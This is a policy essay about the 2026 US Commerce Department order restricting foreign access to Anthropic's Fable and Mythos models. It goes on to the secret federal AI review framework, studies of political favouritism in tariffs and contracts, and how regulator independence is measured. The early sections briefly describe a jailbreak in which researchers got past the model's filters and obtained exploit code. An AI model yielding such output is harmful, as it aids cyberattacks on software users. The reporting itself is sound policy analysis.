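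The legal theory relies on the "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas hands controlled blueprints to a French colleague at the next desk, US law can treat that as an export to France. Commerce appears to have reasoned that letting a foreign national use Fable was the same kind of release.

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to apply the deemed-export rule to the use of Fable. The rule covers the release of "technology" or source code, and a Fable user receives neither. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes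 that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of US technology. The House would hardly have needed the bill if existing law already covered such use.

The government can respond that access to a model may leak technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies. This technique is called distillation, and Anthropic has often complained of Chinese laboratories using it. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rules exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

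Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face and suggests a better argument for the government. Some of a model's answers might count as "technology" if they contain information needed to build or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. But this would justify restricting only those answers. To ban all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which the two sides disputed.

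The letter also does not match the rules it cited well. One rule covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the ban applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as a Canadian nurse. Another lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

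### Why did Commerce act?

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. In that account, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 partly supports this, since the company considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was also an unlikely source for a smear.

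Anthropic responded by testing other models, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, as Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

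These tests suggest that this jailbreak helped attackers very little. They can't show how much a better one would help, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of Fable's cyber abilities. An official who learned on a Thursday night that outsiders had got past the filters could reasonably worry about the next attempt. It is harder to see why that worry required a 90-minute deadline for a model the government had helped test before release.

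A second explanation is that US officials were concerned about who had access to Mythos. Semafor reported that they worried about Anthropic sharing it with partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. The evidence is thin, but this would explain several things that the jailbreak does not. The order covered Mythos, which only selected partners could use anyway. It was aimed at foreigners, though Americans can use a jailbreak just as well. And when Lutnick eased the order, he wrote of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and began with institutions in the United States. But concern about a Korean partner does not explain why Fable had to be withdrawn.

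It is also unclear whether Anthropic broke any understanding with the government. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given notice of the June 9 release several times without hearing an objection. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, though both accounts come from Anthropic's side.

Hostility toward Anthropic is another possible explanation for the order. It came three months after the Pentagon's designation, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Spencer Fane's lawyers also noticed that Lutnick addressed his June 30 letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and not to Amodei, whom the administration had attacked. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and his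 pleasure in it is weak evidence of Lutnick's reasons. Commerce also settled the matter in 18 days, which would be odd if the aim was to ruin the company. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is otherwise scathing about the episode, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Most likely, Amazon's report raised the alarm, worries about foreign access shaped the order, and months of bad relations made officials quicker to assume the worst when Anthropic declined to pull Fable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. If the danger was serious, the government was ordering what a company would not do voluntarily, as product safety regulators sometimes must, but if it was trivial, the government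 was punishing a lawful refusal. Whether the order was retaliation therefore depends heavily on how serious the danger was, and the public has seen only one side's tests of that danger.

### What GPT-5.6 adds

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had planned an open launch but was holding back at the government's request. About 20 companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes them as approved by the government, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

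OpenAI had to wait to release GPT-5.6 even though it had signed a Pentagon contract just as Anthropic was losing its own. This is the best available evidence that the government was worried about a class of models and not just one company. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 roughly matched an earlier version of Mythos on one test of hacking ability.

But the government treated the two companies differently. OpenAI had a month of previews with officials and then received a request. Anthropic received a demand by telephone and, four hours later, an order backed by criminal penalties. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic's model was already on the market and attackers may already have been using it. But GPT-5.5 was also on the market, and it stayed there even though Anthropic had found that it could produce the results in Amazon's report.

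The second case also wasn't independent of the first. By late June, critics had spent two weeks accusing the administration of singling out Anthropic, and restricting another company would have been an obvious way to answer them. OpenAI had also just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. A more informative comparison would be a developer that was on good terms with the White House, had an equally capable model, and refused the request.

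The GPT-5.6 episode greatly strengthens the case for calling the system de facto licensing, whatever it shows about motive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two episodes as confirming an earlier prediction that the voluntary programme would work in practice as compulsory pre-approval. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it would then have had to guess whether Lutnick would send it a letter too. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the June 12 order.

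### The seven-page framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. In early August a group of companies saw and agreed to the final version, which remains unpublished.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported a few leaked details, including that a model is covered if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Excluding them may be realistic, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies, but open models could become just as dangerous.

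The June order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. A smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will be covered. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

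The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the administration's AI testing framework on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

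According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the withheld records include a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, officials told AI companies which partners the government had cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest is dated June 25, so officials were already approving individual customers five weeks before the framework was finished, and they were still doing so in mid-September. The government says it is withholding these emails because the names come from confidential customer lists. Customer confidentiality is a fair concern, but withholding the emails also prevents anyone from checking whether the government has favoured its friends.

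Little is public about who reviews the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing will get and which organizations should do the technical work. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 the president announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The June order gives Clayton's office no role in reviewing models.

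### The testers at the Commerce Department

The government already had an office for testing AI models, the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in November 2023, just after an executive order on AI safety. The institute was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a part of the Commerce Department known mainly for technical measurement. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not require the results to be public.

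The department had created the institute without a statute of its own, so the next administration could remake it without asking Congress. Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left the following month. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its work towards national security and helping industry. It kept testing models, and its current early-access agreements date from May 2026.

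The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and only a consulting role to CAISI's parent agency. There are reasons to choose the NSA, which knows far more about cyberattacks and can handle secrets easily, but it belongs to the Defense Department, which was in court with Anthropic at the time.

CAISI took part in the Fable dispute. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the government's own testers disagreed with the premise of its order. However, this is Anthropic's summary, and it's unclear from it whether anyone consulted CAISI before June 12. The centre also answers to Lutnick, who signed the order, so its researchers would have contradicted their own secretary by objecting in public.

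### Discretion without a check

Suppose that every official involved in June acted honestly. A successor who wanted to hurt a company could still use the same process.

Without a published standard, developers can't tell in advance which models the government will restrict. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. It also imagines officials giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party's. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the partner lists are secret, so it would be hard to find out.

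Officials also don't have to give written reasons. In his letter, Lutnick cited a general danger, that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but gave no facts. Anthropic had to work out the rest from conversations and from a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis of the order. Officials may have good reason to keep details of a jailbreak from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to the company that has to fix it.

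The order had no end date either. It applied "until further notice", and the controls ended when Lutnick was satisfied. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members (two from each party) asked him what criteria and timetable he would use to restore access, and who would decide. Even an 18-day ban is harmful in an industry where a leading model may be overtaken within months, and a longer one could do lasting damage without any official formally refusing a licence.

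Finally, companies have few ways to appeal. The letter that lifted the controls threatens to reimpose them, but Spencer Fane's lawyers found in it no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Export rules generally let a company appeal to an under secretary of commerce, but that official works for the secretary. The 2018 export control law also exempts these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still sue on the grounds that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but its product may be off the market during the case. Anthropic got the controls lifted by negotiating, and Lutnick's department now judges whether the company has kept its side of the deal.

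## Do governments reward loyal firms and punish critics in other industries?

Governments have made too few decisions about frontier AI developers for researchers to settle arguments about motive by comparing cases. But some other government programmes handle thousands of similar requests, so researchers can check whether a company's politics helps predict the decision.

### Tariff exemptions under the first Trump administration

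In 2018 the United States began imposing new tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually covering about $550 billion of imports a year. Importers could request exemptions for particular products. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, which answers to the president, decided these requests alone. It had published criteria, such as whether the product was available outside China, but nobody effectively oversaw how it applied them.

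Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 tariff exemption requests from publicly traded companies with each company's political spending in the 2016 election cycle. That was about two years before the tariffs, so the companies can hardly have donated to win exemptions. Officials approved 1,022 of the requests, or 14.6 percent.

The researchers then estimated how a company's donations to each party, relative to its size, changed its chance of approval. Giving one standard deviation more to Republicans raised the chance by 3.94 percentage points, while giving one standard deviation more to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. For an average request, the chance would be roughly 18.5 percent with the additional Republican donations and 11 percent with the additional Democratic donations. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying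 raised the chance by 2.15 points.

The penalty for giving to Democrats is the more revealing result, because it's hard to see how those donations would make a company worse at explaining why it needs the exemption. Lobbying and donations to the governing party, by contrast, might help because they get the company a meeting where it can make its case.

Companies that give to Democrats may still differ from the rest in ways that matter to trade officials, such as being in different states or industries or employing fewer people. Fotak and colleagues adjusted for these differences in turn and the results for donations held up, though no adjustment can make donations random. The distortion was also limited. Requests that met the published criteria did better, and the researchers estimate that without political spending the office would have approved 928 requests instead of 1,022. The difference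 is a net figure, because some companies gained and others lost out. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers note that their findings cover a single administration, and that they had only started to get data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden.

As a check, they also examined exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs that the same administration imposed in 2018. Here, though, the Commerce Department handled the requests, posted them for public comment and worked under an inspector general. In 14,671 requests from listed companies, neither donations nor lobbying had any detectable relation to the outcome. Officials approved almost 89 percent of them, so companies may have had less to gain from favouritism, but the remaining 1,600 or so refusals were enough for a political pattern to be detectable if there was one.

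The two programmes differed in their products and officials as well as their procedures, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Still, it suggests that a politicized process and a clean one can run at the same time under the same president. The Commerce Department, which ran the clean one, also restricted Anthropic's models in 2026 by private letter, with no public comment.

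### Contracts for connected companies

Tariff relief is a favour that a government can withhold. Contracts are a closer parallel to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the evidence on them comes from several countries and parties.

In a 2013 study, Goldman, Rocholl and So looked at large US companies with former politicians on their boards, before and after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. According to Fotak and colleagues, companies connected to the winning party gained an average of $270 million in procurement contracts relative to other firms, while those connected to the losing party lost $77 million. A Democrat was president throughout, so the shift in contracts did not depend on a change of president.

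Schoenherr (2019) studied South Korea after a new president appointed people from his own networks to run state-owned companies. Private firms in the same networks then won extra public contracts each year equal to 3 percent of their assets, often on poor terms for the public. Schoenherr estimated that this misallocation cost 0.41 percent of South Korea's GDP. The president could reward these firms without intervening in any contract, because he had chosen the people who awarded them. An oversight body could be influenced in the same way if the plan to insulate it covered individual decisions but not appointments.

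In Hungary, none of the ten largest construction firms had political connections in 2008, but six did by 2024, according to *Growth by Intervention* (2026). These figures don't show whether the firms grew because of their connections or acquired connections as they grew. Research cited in *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) is consistent with the first explanation. It found that companies in Brazil won more government contracts if they had backed winning candidates.

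These studies all measure money or personal ties, not what happens to a company that criticizes the government. The evidence on that consists of individual cases.

### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms that had worked for his opponents or for causes he disliked. The order against Jenner & Block told agencies to identify government contractors that used the firm and end their contracts, according to the ABA Journal's *Executive order against Jenner is doubly violative of the Constitution, judge says*. It also limited the firm's access to government buildings and told agencies not to hire its staff. More than 40 percent of Jenner's revenue came from government contractors, subcontractors or their affiliates. The order worked mainly by frightening customers, as Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic did a year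 later.

Trump had been fairly open about his reasons. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its ruling for the firm WilmerHale, quoted him saying there were "a lot of law firms that we're going to be going after". WilmerHale had employed Robert Mueller, who led the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts. By June 2025, when the same court decided *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every judge to rule on one of the orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked it. Judge John Bates, who ruled for Jenner, was appointed by George W. Bush, so the results do not simply reflect which party chose the judges. But the orders were still quite productive for the president. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders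 Targeting Law Firms* recounts that nine other firms made deals with the administration, promising nearly $1 billion of free legal work between them.

The government appealed. In early March 2026 it told the appeals court that it was dropping the appeal, then changed its mind within 24 hours, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump administration maintains ‘chilling effect’ with defence of executive orders*. At the May 14 hearing, its lawyer argued that courts cannot review why a president revokes a security clearance, even if the reason is that someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026)). A serious constitutional argument supports leaving clearances to the president. But if the courts accept the lawyer's version of it, a frontier developer with classified contracts will have no protection against retaliation through clearances,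 one of the areas where it most needs the government's goodwill.

Conservative groups that support the orders told the appeals court that Perkins Coie had "unclean hands" because of its part in what they call the "Russiagate hoax". If Perkins broke professional rules, bar authorities could discipline the lawyers responsible. The firm's alleged misconduct does not explain why the president imposed much the same penalties on firms with different histories.

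### Investigations, licences and launches

An executive order is unusually easy to challenge because it names its target and often gives the reason. Most other powers that a government can use against a single company leave less evidence of who was targeted and why.

Media Matters, a left-leaning press watchdog, published an article criticizing Elon Musk and his social network X. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent the group a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. According to an order of the D.C. Circuit (2025), the commission's requests included the group's studies of advertising on social media, the data behind them, its budgets, and its communications with anyone about labelling content as hate speech or misinformation. The commission said it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally colluded to boycott certain sites for political reasons.

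Media Matters sued in June and won a preliminary injunction in August. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the commission had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus". The evidence included public statements in which the commission's chairman and others presented the investigation as a move against "progressives" and "leftists", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The appeals court voted two to one to leave the injunction in place. Today's General Counsel's *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* reports that the dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

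In April 2026 the commission withdrew the demand. It told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies, banning certain anticompetitive conduct, had resolved the issues, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Media Matters accused the commission of withdrawing the demand to avoid losing the appeal. Both explanations could be true. The settlement suggests that the boycott investigation had some substance, but officials can still send a demand out of spite as part of such an investigation. Media Matters was also lucky that the court blocked the demand so early. Targets usually have to wait and pay their lawyers in the meantime. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, describes it as "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block such a demand before the agency tries to enforce it.

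In broadcasting, the government can also pressure a company by delaying a decision it needs. In 2025 Paramount, which owns the CBS network, wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to approve its merger with the film company Skydance. Trump was suing CBS at the time over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Paramount paid $16 million to settle the suit in early July, and the FCC approved the merger about three weeks later. Paramount said the two were unrelated. The timing looks suspicious, but merger reviews also take months for ordinary reasons, and no court examined whether the settlement and the approval were linked because neither side had reason to sue.

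The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was more direct that September. He suggested that the commission might act against stations carrying the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, whose remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had angered Republicans, and said "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The FCC took no formal action, but ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back within a week. Asterisk also counts threats to broadcasters' licences among the ways that Trump and his allies have punished critics.

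Democratic officials have done similar things. The New York regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* served under a Democratic governor. Democratic leaders appoint the voting members of the California Coastal Commission, which reviews projects that affect the shore. In October 2024 the commission voted six to four against a military plan to let SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, launch up to 50 rockets a year from a base on the coast. Commissioners had real questions about sonic booms and wildlife, and about whether launches that mostly served SpaceX's own business should be exempt from the state's permit rules. But several of them also brought up Musk's politics. The chair complained that he had "aggressively injected himself into the presidential race". Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, criticized the commissioners for bringing up Musk's politics.

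SpaceX sued, alleging retaliation for Musk's speech. The vote had little practical effect, because the commission's objection does not bind the federal government, and the Air Force later approved up to 100 launches a year. A company without the military's support might have had to wait for a court to rule. Officials who are supposed to be somewhat removed from elected politicians can also retaliate, even without orders to do so.

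### How one example silences other companies

A government can change what companies say by punishing only some of its critics. Suppose ten companies oppose a new policy and all think the government is very unlikely to retaliate. Officials then publicly punish one of them. The other nine have lost nothing, but each now has to assume that speaking out is much riskier than it thought. Officials face the political and legal consequences of only one attack, but they may silence all ten companies.

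Investors already seem to expect political donations to affect who gets tariff exemptions. Fotak and colleagues found that when the trade office approved exemptions for companies that donated mostly to Democrats, those companies' share prices rose about 2 percent more than expected over five days. They found no significant rise for companies that donated mostly to Republicans, presumably because investors had expected those companies to get exemptions. The researchers also suggest that fear of punishment may be one reason so many companies donate to both parties.

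Two briefs from the Anthropic litigation describe how other companies see the threat. In the first, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations warned that their members would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Many members had built Claude into their own products, and some could not tell which lines of their code it had helped to write. They spent weeks trying to work out what Hegseth's post required, including whether a cloud company that offered Claude alongside other models had to stop. These companies had not criticized anyone, but a supplier's dispute with the government disrupted their work, which gives them a reason to prefer less outspoken suppliers.

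The second brief came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and four other groups, including the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) argued that the designation signaled to the whole business community that it "would be wise to dissociate from" Anthropic. The groups' lawyers came from Perkins Coie, which had itself been the target of an executive order, had beaten it in the trial court, and was now willing to sign a brief against the Pentagon. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* records that Susman Godfrey, another of the four firms that sued, represented Media Matters. So although public punishment frightens some companies, a public victory may embolden others.

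Both briefs argue that companies will hold back, but neither measures how many have. This is difficult to measure because companies rarely announce that they have decided to keep quiet. Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, come closest to a general count. They used a language model to search about 52,000 news stories and press releases for public stances by 836 large companies on nine partisan issues, such as climate change and abortion. The average company took about two stances in 2021 but only 0.7 in 2024. This decline came before Trump returned to office, so it isn't evidence that his second administration chilled corporate speech. Companies also tend to speak when an issue is in the news, so they may have taken fewer stances just because these issues received less coverage.

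### Why delay is expensive

A company deciding whether to criticize an official has to consider how long retaliation would last before a court intervened. In a hypothetical example, a company earns $2 billion a year from the government and from customers the government can influence. If it criticizes an official, it has a 20 percent chance of losing all of this revenue until a judge restores it.

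If the judge takes six months, the company would lose $1 billion, so a 20 percent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $200 million. If the judge takes one month, the expected cost is about $33 million. If speaking out is worth $50 million to the company, perhaps because it might help defeat a bad rule, the company will speak when it expects a ruling in one month and keep quiet when it expects one in six, even though it is certain to win either way.

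Publicly retaliating against one company can also silence others. In the same example, before anyone has seen the government retaliate, the company might put the risk at 2 percent. With the slow judge, speaking then has an expected cost of only $20 million and is still worthwhile. After watching a competitor lose its contracts, the company raises its estimate to 20 percent and stays silent.

A faster remedy can make up for some uncertainty. If the company has an 80 percent chance of relief after one month and a 20 percent chance of losing the revenue for two years, its expected cost is about $187 million, slightly less than if relief were guaranteed after six months. Reformers who want companies to speak freely should therefore care as much about how quickly a remedy arrives as about how reliably it does.

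The example understates the harm from slow courts in one respect, because it assumes that customers come back as soon as the judge rules. TechNet and the other associations wrote that replacing Claude would take some of their members at least six months of development. A contractor that has finished that work has little reason to undo it for a supplier that the government has attacked once. But the example also overstates the early losses, since few companies would lose all their exposed revenue on the first day.

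### What the known cases leave out

The cases in this section are an unrepresentative sample of what governments do. They became known because the target sued or an official boasted. Courts made no findings about the government's motive for targeting the law firms that made deals, and a company that gives in after a private phone call may leave no record, so a good deal of retaliation probably goes undetected. But news coverage biases the sample in the other direction, because journalists are more likely to cover an accusation of persecution than the dull paperwork that justified the decision.

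The tariff study largely avoids this problem because it covers both refused and approved requests and does not rely on complaints. It can show a pattern across thousands of decisions, but it cannot prove the motive behind any one of them. A company that gave to Democrats and lost its request could not have used a 3.4-point average difference to show that it would otherwise have won.

Retaliation is even harder to prove when the target has broken a rule. If many companies commit the same violation and officials pursue only the one that criticized them, that company is both guilty and a victim of retaliation. To prove it, the company would need to show that officials chose to ignore similar violations by friendlier firms, and the files on those violations are usually confidential.

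## What makes a regulator independent, and does independence on paper work?

Officials' reasons for choosing a particular target are hard to prove afterwards, so many countries try to keep politicians out of such decisions. They have set up independent regulators in areas such as electricity, telecommunications, medicines and financial markets, and political scientists have studied how well these bodies resist pressure. The research predates AI regulators, but an AI regulator would rely on much the same legal protections.

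### What each protection blocks

Suppose a president wants an AI regulator to block the next model of a company that has criticized the government. The simplest method is to put a loyalist in charge. This is harder if more than one branch controls the appointment, for example if the legislature must confirm the president's nominee. But that requirement does little when one party controls both branches, and the post may stay empty when rival parties control them.

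A fixed term forces a president to wait before replacing a regulator who won't cooperate. A multi-member board with staggered terms forces a longer wait. On a board of seven where one seat falls vacant each year, a new president gets a majority only with the fourth appointment, near the end of a four-year term. Until then, the president has to pressure several people, any of whom can object in public. But boards act more slowly than a single head, which is a serious drawback when a dangerous model is already on the market. Long terms that cannot be renewed protect members better, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

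Fixed terms do little to protect regulators if the president can dismiss them at will. For-cause removal protection removes that threat where the constitution permits it. As a partial substitute, Jamison suggests rules that nobody may change for a set period, so that even a compliant new appointee would have to follow them.

The president could also leave the board in place and cut its budget. A regulator with its own source of funding can ignore this threat. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) points out that the Federal Reserve is funded by interest on government securities. Few other agencies could copy this arrangement, and the usual alternative is a fee on the regulated industry. In frontier AI, only a handful of companies would pay that fee, and a regulator might hesitate to upset the largest.

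A regulator that controls its own staffing can stop the president from moving a stubborn investigator to another job or installing a friendly one. This may matter more in AI than elsewhere, because technical staff would judge whether a model had passed its tests, and board members would rarely be able to check their judgment.

A narrow mandate limits the damage even a loyalist can do. If the law lets the regulator block models only for helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the regulator cannot lawfully block one for being "woke". But it also cannot act on a danger the legislature failed to foresee.

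Finally, the law can ban instructions about individual cases, such as an order to open or drop one. This protection targets retaliation and favouritism most directly, but it is probably the easiest to evade, because instructions given by phone leave little trace.

### Scoring two AI regulators

To compare regulators, researchers turn such rules into numbers. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted an index of formal independence from earlier work on central banks. It runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and averages five dimensions, which count equally:

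- the status of the agency's head
- the status of its board members
- its relationship with government and parliament
- its financial and organizational autonomy
- its regulatory powers

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries. The average score was 0.41 and the highest 0.83.

The first of two imaginary AI bodies is an office inside a ministry. The minister appoints its director and a small board for three years, can dismiss them at will and can reappoint them any number of times. They may hold other government posts with permission and need not be independent. The office answers fully to the minister, who can overturn its decisions, and it sends parliament an annual report for information. The ministry funds the office, controls its budget and hires its staff, but shares decisions about internal organization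 with it.

The second body is a commission with its own statute, which declares it independent. Government and parliament jointly appoint its chair and members for a single seven-year term. The law requires them to be independent and bars them from holding any other government office. The government can dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy. The commission must send annual reports to government and parliament for information, and ministers can overrule it under stated conditions. The government and fees fund it, and the national audit office checks its budget. The commission controls its own organization and staff.

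Both bodies share their regulatory powers with the government, which keeps export controls and procurement. The sums below show the head's scores for term, appointment, dismissal, other offices, renewal and required independence, in that order. The next two sums are in the same order as the descriptions above.

| Dimension | Office in a ministry | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0.50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 6 = 0.12 | (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.87 |
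| Board | same terms: 0.12 | same terms: 0.87 |
| Government and parliament | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.17 | (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.33) ÷ 4 = 0.67 |
| Finances and organization | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.50) ÷ 4 = 0.13 | (0.50 + 0.67 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.79 |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The commission scores the same as Sweden's medicines regulator in Gilardi's data, and the office scores a little below Germany's medicines institute, at 0.21. The office might deserve a zero, the score Gilardi gives when a ministry regulates directly and no separate authority exists. This was true of about a fifth of his cases.

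The index score changes oddly when small changes are made to the commission. If the government could dismiss the chair and members at will, the score would fall only from 0.69 to 0.65, although a president with that power could make a seven-year term worthless. If ministers could overrule every decision without conditions, it would fall only to 0.67. But if the commission did not have to share its powers, the score would rise to 0.84, higher than that of any regulator in the 2005 sample. The index also has no item for staggered terms or for a ban on instructions in individual cases.

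Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, tried to improve on such indices. They used data from 175 agencies worldwide to estimate how closely each rule was related to an underlying level of independence, rather than fixing the weights in advance. They dropped the items on exclusive powers, on who appoints the head and board, and on reporting to parliament, because these did not fit the rest. This shows only that appointment rules are a poor guide to an agency's other protections, and they may still help against pressure.

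### Do regulators with stronger laws resist politicians better?

Actual independence is much harder to measure, because politicians rarely write down the pressure they apply. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, measured it indirectly through the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 West European regulators. They calculated how often an agency changed its chief executive within six months of a change of government, and its overall rate of chief executive turnover.

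Some of these departures were blatant. After the Greek election of March 2004, the entire board of the financial markets regulator left and a new chief executive took over. More often, governments declined to reappoint an official, as Britain's Labour government did in 2000 with Mr Bridgeman, the Conservative-appointed head of the Office of Fair Trading. Press reports at the time said some people thought he was not up to the job, while others thought he had lost it for refusing politically inspired demands to investigate industries without evidence of wrongdoing.

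The measure has a weakness, since a chief executive who always obeys the government may also keep the job for years. Hanretty and Koop reply that only 26 people in their data served 12 years or more, and that 18 of them led agencies where no change of government had been followed by a quick change of chief executive. This only partly answers the objection, because a sufficiently obedient official could also keep the job under every new government.

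They found that the law matters, though modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence went with about 0.2 points more actual independence, on a scale where the standard deviation between agencies was 0.82. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had roughly twice the effect. To make its regulator as independent as the German counterpart, BaFin, Greece would have had to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

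The result is somewhat fragile. Without adjustments, formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The link appeared only after Hanretty and Koop adjusted for the rule of law and the number of veto players (parties or institutions that must agree before a government can act). One possible reason is that politicians write weaker statutes where other restraints already protect regulators. Consistent with this, Gilardi found less formal independence in countries with more veto players. The effect of the law also lost statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

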